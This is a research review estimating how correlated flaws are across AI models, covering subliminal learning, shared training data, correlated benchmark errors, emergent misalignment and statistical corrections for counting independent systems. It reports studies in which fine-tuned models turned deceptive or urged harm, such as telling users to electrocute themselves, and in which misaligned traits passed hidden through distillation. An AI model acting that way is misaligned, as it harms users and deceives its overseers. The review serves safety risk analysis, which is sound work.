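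Traits can also pass from one model to another without appearing in the training text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one version, researchers instruct a teacher model to love wolves, for example, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They delete anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then names wolves as its favourite animal more often than before. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general finding for Qwen2.5-7B. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Cloud and colleagues also showed that misaligned behaviour can spread through distillation.

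The effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, raised the share of a Qwen model's answers that named wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% when they used the same opening instruction as in training. Without any opening instruction, the share was only 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small adapter.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find subliminal learning after training all the weights of a much smaller model, so it doesn't occur only with adapters. The researchers also varied what the teacher and student had in common. For each combination, they trained many students and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students' teacher had no such preference. The gain is the increase in the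 probability of naming that animal.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (copies of one model) | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Random starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
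| Neither family nor architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Hidden transfer was by far the strongest between copies of one model, which a count of training runs already treats as one. Between separately trained models it was weak, though more common than chance would explain. These were small models with harmless preferences, and lists of numbers can't carry much information. Tang and colleagues cite two other studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary prose. For separate training runs, the bigger worry is probably what a student model can learn simply by imitating the teacher's text.

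### Shared data, methods and incentives

Developers that never use one another's models still train on large parts of the public internet, so their models can pick up the same facts, popular mistakes and ideas about how an AI behaves. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that tendencies relevant to alignment form during pre-training and continue to influence the model later. A tendency that comes from common web text could therefore appear in many developers' models. The web also contains more and more text written by AI models, so training on it increasingly resembles distillation.

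Most large models are also transformers, a design that dates from 2017, but this may matter less than the data. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) looked briefly at Mamba models, which have a different design, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse. They also found that better models make more similar mistakes, and that this trend is stronger among models post-trained to follow instructions. This suggests post-training makes models more alike, though the analysis was preliminary.

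Models trained with the same method can still turn out differently. If reinforcement learning gave each model a 1% chance of some flaw, separate training runs could still be independent. But nobody knows the chance, which could be 1% or 50%, so finding the flaw in one model would be a reason to expect it in others trained the same way. For anyone estimating the risk in advance, the outcomes are therefore linked.

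Benchmarks and market pressure are the weakest channel, because they give developers only a common incentive. Developers want high scores on the same tests and approval from the same kinds of customer, so they tend to keep the versions that do well on both. Meta made 27 private entries on Chatbot Arena in one month, which shows how much of this selection a developer can do. If a leaderboard rewards flattery, several companies could end up with flattering models without copying one another. The studies of correlated errors don't measure this channel separately from the others.

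### How alike the mistakes are

Most of the evidence on how similar models are comes from comparing their answers to test questions. Good models agree on most answers because both are right, so raw agreement overstates how alike they are. Suppose two models each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, both will be right on 81 questions and both wrong on one, so their results will match on 82. If each model got only 50 right, their results would match on 50.

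Goel and colleagues start from a measure that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed matches − expected matches) ÷ (1 − expected matches)

If the two good models match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. If the two weaker ones match on 75%, their similarity is also (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.5. The good models agree more often, but their mistakes overlap to the same degree. The full version of the measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

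Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups.

Kim and colleagues account for accuracy by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

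They also estimated how much several factors add to agreement between models. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more than two average ones. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 points, sharing an architecture 8, and the same accuracy advantage 5. Some of the architecture effect may come from shared weights, since fine-tunes keep their parent model's architecture.

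Two other studies also find that models from different families are nearly as alike as models from the same one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine families, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images. Both measured how strongly models' successes and failures on the same questions correlate with each other, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

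| Test | Models in the same family | Models in different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Hidden Clones*, questions about images | 0.67 | 0.53 |

These correlations partly reflect the questions. If some questions are hard for everybody, even models with nothing in common tend to fail on the same ones. An error in the answer key has a similar effect, because good models will agree on the correct answer and all be marked wrong. As models improve, such questions probably make up more of their remaining mistakes, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement. Goel and colleagues found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain their trend.

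*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors when they estimated quantities, a task with no tempting wrong options.

The figures for forecasting are more clearly inflated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had arrived at that habit independently.

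#### When all the models fail

A risk estimate depends more on how often many models fail at once than on how often the average pair does. Chen gave competition-style maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). If their errors had been independent, this would practically never have happened, even if each model had missed half the problems. The rate was also about 2.5 times what the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and some may have wrong answer keys, but pairwise figures seem to understate how often all the models fail together.

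Kim and colleagues simulated the effect on hiring. They had 20 employers rank the same applicants with randomly chosen models from five companies, and each employer interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, the share would have been about 0.3% (0.75^20).

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among the models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so all 15 rarely failed together.

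#### Open-ended answers

Different models also give similar responses to requests that have no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and reported detailed results for 25. It scored how similar each pair of responses was in meaning, with 1 as identical. Responses from different models to the same request averaged 0.71 to 0.82, while responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both opened an advertisement for phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

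Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two advertisements for phone cases will resemble each other whoever writes them. Among responses that answered the same request with different ideas, the typical similarity score was already 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the reported similarity therefore comes from answering the same request.

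Some similarity remains, though, as the pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. Neither study asked people the same questions, so it is unclear how unusual this is. Rivers are also a common image for time in human writing, and the models may have learned it there.

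### How much really varies

Models that make similar mistakes can still have different dispositions. In autumn 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often leading models guess, rather than admit they don't know, when they can't answer a factual question correctly. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 11% and 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. Some of the gap may come from differences in the models' effort settings. Still, these companies' models have very different habits, even though the companies face much the same competition and train on much the same web.

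The flaws that matter here, unwanted goals and deception, are dispositions, so they are more like a readiness to guess than a mistake in algebra. Post-training probably influences them a lot. Correlations between test scores may therefore overstate how often two developers' models would share such a flaw. None of the studies of correlated errors tested for a hidden goal.

Retraining a model with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, shows how much chance affects the result when the data, architecture and method stay the same. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports on models of five sizes, each trained with ten different seeds. With shared data and methods, models of the same size were about equally accurate but agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

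*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different random seeds. The models' predictions became less alike partway through training. The larger models then slowly became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. The largest had only 410 million parameters. If the trend continues at larger sizes, two frontier models with the same data and methods could be very similar in most respects.

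But averages can hide rare failures. Two of the 50 runs in van der Wal and colleagues' collection were outliers, with unusual accuracy and sudden jumps in their training error. Both were among the ten runs of the largest size, which differed only in their seed. A rare bad property could likewise appear in one of many otherwise similar runs. The outliers are some evidence that separate training runs are separate draws even when only the seed differs, though the runs were small and instability in training is a different problem from a bad disposition.

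### Whether a fine-tune is a new draw

Some fine-tunes pick up traits that their parent never showed, so a thousand fine-tunes of one base model can amount to more than one independent sample.

In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure computer code in 2025, and the model also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because the broad change emerges from narrow training. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate of harmful answers was about 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions that they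 had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained each open model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two random seeds. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the 12 open models, two became clearly misaligned with both seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither. For those three, the same parent model and data led to different results depending on the seed, as one would expect if each fine-tune were an independent random draw.

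Parents also differ greatly in how easily they change. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 narrow datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out test questions from the same subject area as the training data. If r is the rate of a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is

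(r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now behaves badly every time. The average score ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since the model also did worse on ordinary tests. The adapters reached only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, so it might change more under full training.

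The two studies' results on model size conflict. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, while the most susceptible model in the other study has 14 billion. The training data may explain the difference. Insecure code was also a weak trigger for Domingues and colleagues, producing on average almost no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, while some of the other datasets had much larger effects.

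#### The case for inheritance

Even models that narrow fine-tuning has made misaligned partly resemble their pre-trained parents. Zhang and colleagues compared the two question by question and found an average correlation of about 0.3 between their harmlessness scores on the two larger sets of questions. Fine-tunes were somewhat more likely to give bad answers to questions that the parent had answered badly, but the parent's scores left most of the variation unexplained. The parent's internal response to a question predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in the fine-tune's scores.

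Different narrow training can also produce much the same behavior. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material. On unrelated questions, they gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time. When the researchers tested 50 of the medical model's misaligned answers on the other two, they found that the financial model had become more inclined to give all 50 and the sports model 49. One explanation is that the parent model already had a latent tendency that any of the three datasets could bring out, in which case the three fine-tunes are not independent of one another.

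Models with similar overall rates can still behave differently. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' scores differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight kinds of bad behaviour. Most of the largest gaps were in deception.

#### What ordinary fine-tuning does

Most people who fine-tune a model don't train it on harmful examples. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained their models on good answers to the same prompts, and these versions showed almost no emergent misalignment. Even with bad data, stopping training earlier would have avoided misalignment in five of the seven cases where Schreiber and Goldstein saw it, while keeping at least 90% of the skill the training was meant to teach.

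Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a substantial increase in harmful answers in every case tested. The researchers trained each model with five seeds, and in the most extreme case the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across them. The seed therefore affected how much safety the model lost, but not whether it lost any. Because this kind of damage is so predictable, it makes little sense to count each fine-tune as another chance for it.

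A fine-tuned model is therefore mostly not an independent sample for defects that arose in pre-training, but it is a partly independent one for dispositions that further training can create. The chance that such a disposition appears depends heavily on the training data and the parent model.

A risk estimate could therefore include one shared chance that a family of fine-tunes inherits each flaw its parent might have, plus a smaller separate chance that each member picks up a flaw from its own training. Nobody knows how small that separate chance is for the tens of thousands of fine-tunes on Hugging Face, because researchers have mostly studied training data that they expected to cause trouble.

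## From raw counts to an effective number of independent draws

If separately counted systems tend to share flaws, 33 of them count as fewer than 33 independent draws. Statisticians have a standard correction for this overlap, but they designed it for a different question, and it can badly understate the chance that at least one system is bad.

### The standard correction

The correction is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

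Here n is the number of systems and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two of them. If ρ is 0, finding a flaw in one system doesn't change the chance of finding it in another, and the effective number is n. If ρ is 1, either every system has the flaw or none does, and the effective number is 1. If ρ is between 0 and 1 and each system has the flaw with probability p, finding it in one system raises the chance of finding it in another from p to p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 1% and ρ = 0.3, the chance rises from 1% to about 31%.

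For 33 systems, the effective number is about 7.9 at ρ = 0.1 and 3.1 at ρ = 0.3. With p = 1%, the chance of at least one bad system would fall from 28% to about 8% or 3%, respectively.

As n grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, even 150,000 systems would be equivalent to no more than ten independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the correction to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The first five models alone were equivalent to about 2.0. In the estimation task in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, the correlation was 0.59, so a team of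 30 different models would be equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones.

### A formula made for averages

The correction comes from survey statistics. People in the same household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing five of them gives a less precise average than interviewing five strangers. If each answer has variance v, the average of n independent answers has variance v/n. If each pair of answers has correlation ρ, this variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because each answer is correlated with the n − 1 others. The effective number is the number of independent answers that would give the same variance.

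The precision of an average depends on how much the number of bad systems varies, but the chance of at least one bad system depends only on how often that number is zero.

In Kohli's data, the nine models were wrong about 32% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, at least one model would have been wrong on about 97% of the sentence pairs. With 2.2 independent models, the figure would have been 58%. All nine were right on 290 of the 1,000 pairs, so at least one was wrong on 71%, the rate expected from about 3.2 independent models.

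### Two test cases

The flaws that matter here are far rarer than errors that occur on a third of the questions. Two hypothetical cases show how the correction performs when the average p is 1%.

In Case A, all developers use the same training method. The method has a 10% chance of being risky, in which case each system independently has a 10% chance of having the flaw. Otherwise, no system has it.

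In Case B, there is a 0.5% chance that something, such as poisoned data that all developers use, contaminates every system. Otherwise, each system independently has about a 0.5% chance of being contaminated.

ρ is the chance that two given systems are both bad minus p², all divided by p(1 − p). In Case A, that chance is 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%, so ρ ≈ 0.09. In Case B, the chance is just over 0.5%, nearly all of it from contamination, so ρ ≈ 0.50.

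The table compares the exact chance of at least one bad system with the chance that the correction gives:

| Systems | All independent | Case A, exact | Case A, corrected | Case B, exact | Case B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 7.2% | 5.9% | 6.3% | 1.8% |
| 33 | 28% | 9.7% | 8.1% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 300 | 95% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 78% | 2.0% |

The correction works fairly well in Case A. With 33 systems, the exact chance is 10% × (1 − 0.9^33) = 9.7%. Adding systems can never raise it above 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the method is safe, in which case the number of systems makes no difference.

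In Case B, the correction is wrong by a factor of eight at 33 systems and almost 40 at 300. The rare contamination makes the correlation high, so the effective number stays at about two. But most of the risk comes from each system's own 0.5% chance, and that risk grows with every new system.

The average number of bad systems is 0.33 out of 33 with or without correlation. Correlation lowers the chance of at least one bad system, but when any appear, they tend to come in larger groups.

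### Why the average correlation is not enough

We can work backwards from the exact chance to the number of independent systems that would give it. For 33 systems, that number is about 10 in Case A and 17 in Case B, even though the correlation in Case B is over five times as high. Any formula that uses only n and ρ, and gives a smaller number when ρ is larger, will therefore rank these two cases incorrectly.

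Geneticists face a similar problem when they test many neighbouring DNA markers and want to know the chance of at least one false alarm. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* describes several formulas for the effective number of tests. When all pairs are equally correlated, one formula reduces to roughly 1 + (n − 1)(1 − ρ²). It gives about 33 draws in Case A and 25 in Case B, overstating the effective number in both cases.

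In a study of barley, *Performance of Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms versus Haplotypes for Genome-Wide Association Analysis*, researchers avoided the problem by shuffling their data many times to find how strict each test had to be to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%. They then calculated how many independent tests would need the same strictness, which came to 1,164 for single markers and 521 for markers grouped into blocks. Nobody can rerun the AI industry thousands of times, so an effective number of AI systems has to come from assumptions about how flaws arise.

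Credit analysts have studied the same mathematics because banks worry about many borrowers defaulting together. Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, describe models in which all borrowers share a default probability Q that is itself uncertain. Once Q is known, defaults are independent. Applied to AI systems, the chance of at least one bad system is

1 − average of (1 − Q)^n

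The average p and the correlation fix only the averages of Q and Q², but the formula also depends on the averages of Q³, Q⁴ and so on up to Qⁿ. In *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019) consider 100 borrowers who each have a 1.7% chance of default, with a correlation of 1/6. With only these figures fixed, the number of defaults in a one-in-a-hundred bad outcome could be anywhere from 2 to 55.

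Frey and McNeil compared four common smooth distributions for Q with the same average and correlation, and found that the distributions diverged only beyond the 99th percentile. They concluded that the choice among them hardly matters in practice.

That result is about large losses, but smoothness also helps here. With the same average and correlation as Case B, the beta distribution, one of the four, gives a 4% chance of at least one bad system among 33. The correction's 1.9% would then be wrong by a factor of two instead of eight.

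The disagreement is about whether each system has a chance of its own that shared causes can't remove. In Case B it does, while under the beta distribution Q is nearly always close to zero. Engineers who assess nuclear plants often have to account for both individual and shared causes. A handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a simple model that splits a component's failure probability into one part for failures of that component alone and another for failures that disable the whole group at once. Case B has this structure, with about half the probability in each part. According to the handbook, plant operators now typically use more detailed models, which also allow some components in a group to fail together while others keep working.

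AI training probably has individual accidents of this kind too. Even among small models that differed only in random seed, two of the ten runs at the largest size went wrong in ways the others didn't. If large runs behave similarly, the standard correction will understate the chance of at least one bad system.

### A tree of developers, runs and derivatives

Both cases treat all pairs of systems alike, but two fine-tunes of one model have more in common than two models from rival companies. *Correlation Structures of Correlated Binomial Models and Implied Default Distribution* points out that a tree-like network should produce a completely different pattern of correlation from a network in which every pair is linked in the same way.

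Suppose a flaw can enter at any of four levels: the whole industry, one developer, one training run or one derivative. It then affects everything below that point. Let g, a, b and c be the chances that it enters at each level, and suppose that these events are independent. With D developers, R training runs and V derivatives, the chance of at least one bad system is

1 − (1 − g) × (1 − a)^D × (1 − b)^R × (1 − c)^V

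Each level has its own count and probability, so there is no need to choose a single unit or estimate an average correlation.

As an example, take the 12 developers and 33 models on Epoch AI's list and treat each model as a separate training run. The probabilities are assumptions, chosen so that each run has a total chance of about 1%:

- g = 0.2% for a cause that affects the whole industry
- a = 0.3% for each developer
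- b = 0.5% for each training run

Without derivatives, the chance of at least one bad system is 18%, the same as for about 20 independent systems that each have a 1% chance of being bad. Under these assumptions, the correlation is about 0.5 between two runs by the same developer and 0.2 between runs by different developers, with an average of 0.23 over all pairs. Applying the standard correction to that average would give only 3.9 independent systems and a 4% chance of at least one bad system.

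#### An inherited flaw

Now suppose that five of the 33 models are open-weight, come from different developers and have 20,000 derivatives each. If the flaw can only be inherited, c is zero and the 100,000 derivatives do not raise the chance of at least one bad system, but they do increase how far a flaw spreads. There is a 4% chance that at least one of the five parents is bad, and if one is, about 20,000 derivatives are bad too.

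Researchers study this kind of simultaneous failure, among other risks, in groups of AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that many agents will rely on a small number of similar models if current trends continue. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the risk of shared failures as highest when all the agents use the same base model.

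The derivatives start to matter for the chance of at least one if their own training can introduce the flaw:

| Chance that a derivative's own training adds the flaw (c) | Chance of at least one bad system |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| 1 in 10 million | 19% |
| 1 in a million | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% |

If c is about 1 in 500,000, the derivatives contribute as much as all the other levels combined. Nobody has measured c for ordinary fine-tuning, and a test of a few thousand fine-tunes would be far too small to tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million. The number of derivatives used here is also on the high side. With 3,000, which is closer to the estimate for models near the frontier, the chance in the last row would be 21%.

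#### Deliberate misuse

The tree represents misuse poorly because people remove refusals on purpose. For misuse, it makes more sense to count the people who would use a model to cause serious harm. Assume there are 1,000 of them, and that each one who gets a cooperative model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding because of it.

If the five parent models exist only in their original form and 1% of the 1,000 people get past the refusals, ten people get help and the chance of at least one success is 0.1%. If safety-stripped derivatives are easy to find and half of the people get one, 500 people get help and the chance is 4.9%. The 100,000 derivatives therefore raise this risk almost fiftyfold, although they added nothing to the risk from the inherited flaw.

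Most of that increase may come from the first few stripped versions that are easy to find and run, in which case the other derivatives add little. The increase could also be much smaller if the original models refuse less often than the example assumes. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, models complied with 42% of requests when the user claimed to be doing research. If 42% of the 1,000 people could get help from the original models, the risk would already be 4.1%, and stripped versions would add less than one percentage point.

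### Whether to count developers, runs or derivatives

People who want a single number still have to choose a unit, and the choice between developers and training runs depends on where flaws enter. In the example, each run has about a 0.8% chance of being bad because of flaws that aren't industry-wide. The chance of at least one bad system would be 9% if all those flaws came from developers and 23% if they all came from individual runs.

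Counting developers makes most sense if flaws come from a company's methods and priorities. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that combining several safety techniques protects against failure only to the extent that the techniques fail in different ways. If a company's techniques all miss the same flaw, combining them won't protect any of its models from it.

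The count of twelve developers can be challenged as too high or too low. It may be too high because the developers are not independent of one another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counts of providers or model families may overstate a group's diversity. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear sign that models from the same family had more similar errors than other models, which suggests that family membership is a poor guide to which models share ordinary mistakes. By contrast, the NRC's preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures at nuclear plants found a sharp drop across reactor units, with only 10% involving similar components in different units.

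Twelve may also be too few, because models from one company can differ in ways that matter. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive in internal tests.

One advantage of counting training runs is that each run, unlike a fine-tune, starts from new random weights and so is a new chance for an accident. Researchers can also check whether two models come from separate runs, at least for open models, by testing whether their weights share an origin.

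The main objection to counting runs is that systems with separate weights can still have flaws with the same cause. In Case A, doubling the number of runs from 33 to 66 raises the chance of at least one bad system only from 9.7% to 10.0%. Runs are also too coarse a unit for counting flaws that arise in post-training.

The argument for counting every derivative is that a rare event is more likely to occur when it has more opportunities, and derivatives provide far more of them than anything else. Each trained derivative has new weights that the original developer has usually not tested. Fine-tuning the same parent on the same data has sometimes produced a misaligned model with one random seed but not with another, so some derivatives do give a rare event a separate chance to occur.

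But a derivative count is useful only when multiplied by a probability estimated for derivatives. A 1% chance of a bad system might be reasonable for a new training run, but applied to 100,000 derivatives it would imply about 1,000 bad systems. For misuse, the number of versions is also a poor estimate of how many people would use one to do harm.

For accidental flaws, the number of training runs is the best starting point of the three counts. If company-wide causes dominate, the number of developers, which is lower, is the better figure. Derivatives should be a separate term in the calculation, with a much smaller probability. This is a judgement about where flaws are likely to enter, and a good measurement of c could overturn it.

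### Capability and reach

All these calculations treat one bad system as equal to another. A flawed model that few people use and that can do little is less dangerous than a flawed model with millions of users. To allow for this, multiply each system's chance of having the flaw (p) by the chance that the flaw would then lead to serious harm (h). The chance of serious harm from at least one of n similar, independent systems is

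1 − (1 − p × h)^n

For example, suppose 33 large models each have p = 1% and h = 10%. The chance of serious harm is about 3%. Now suppose 100,000 small derivatives each have p = 1 in 100,000 and h = 1 in 10,000. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them is bad, but the chance of serious harm is only 0.01%.

Reach affects h because even a very small failure rate can produce many failures when people use a system millions of times, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes. If a bad model has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing serious harm per use, h is about 10% after a million uses and 0.01% after 1,000.

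Repeated uses of one model are not fully independent either. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models each judge the same answers ten times. On the more balanced of their two test sets, a model's ten judgements contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A million similar requests may therefore reveal fewer different failures than a smaller number of varied ones.

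The number of users can also be misleading. An unreleased model may have only a few hundred users at its developer, but if it writes much of the company's code or helps to train its successor, a flaw in it could do more damage than one in a popular chatbot.
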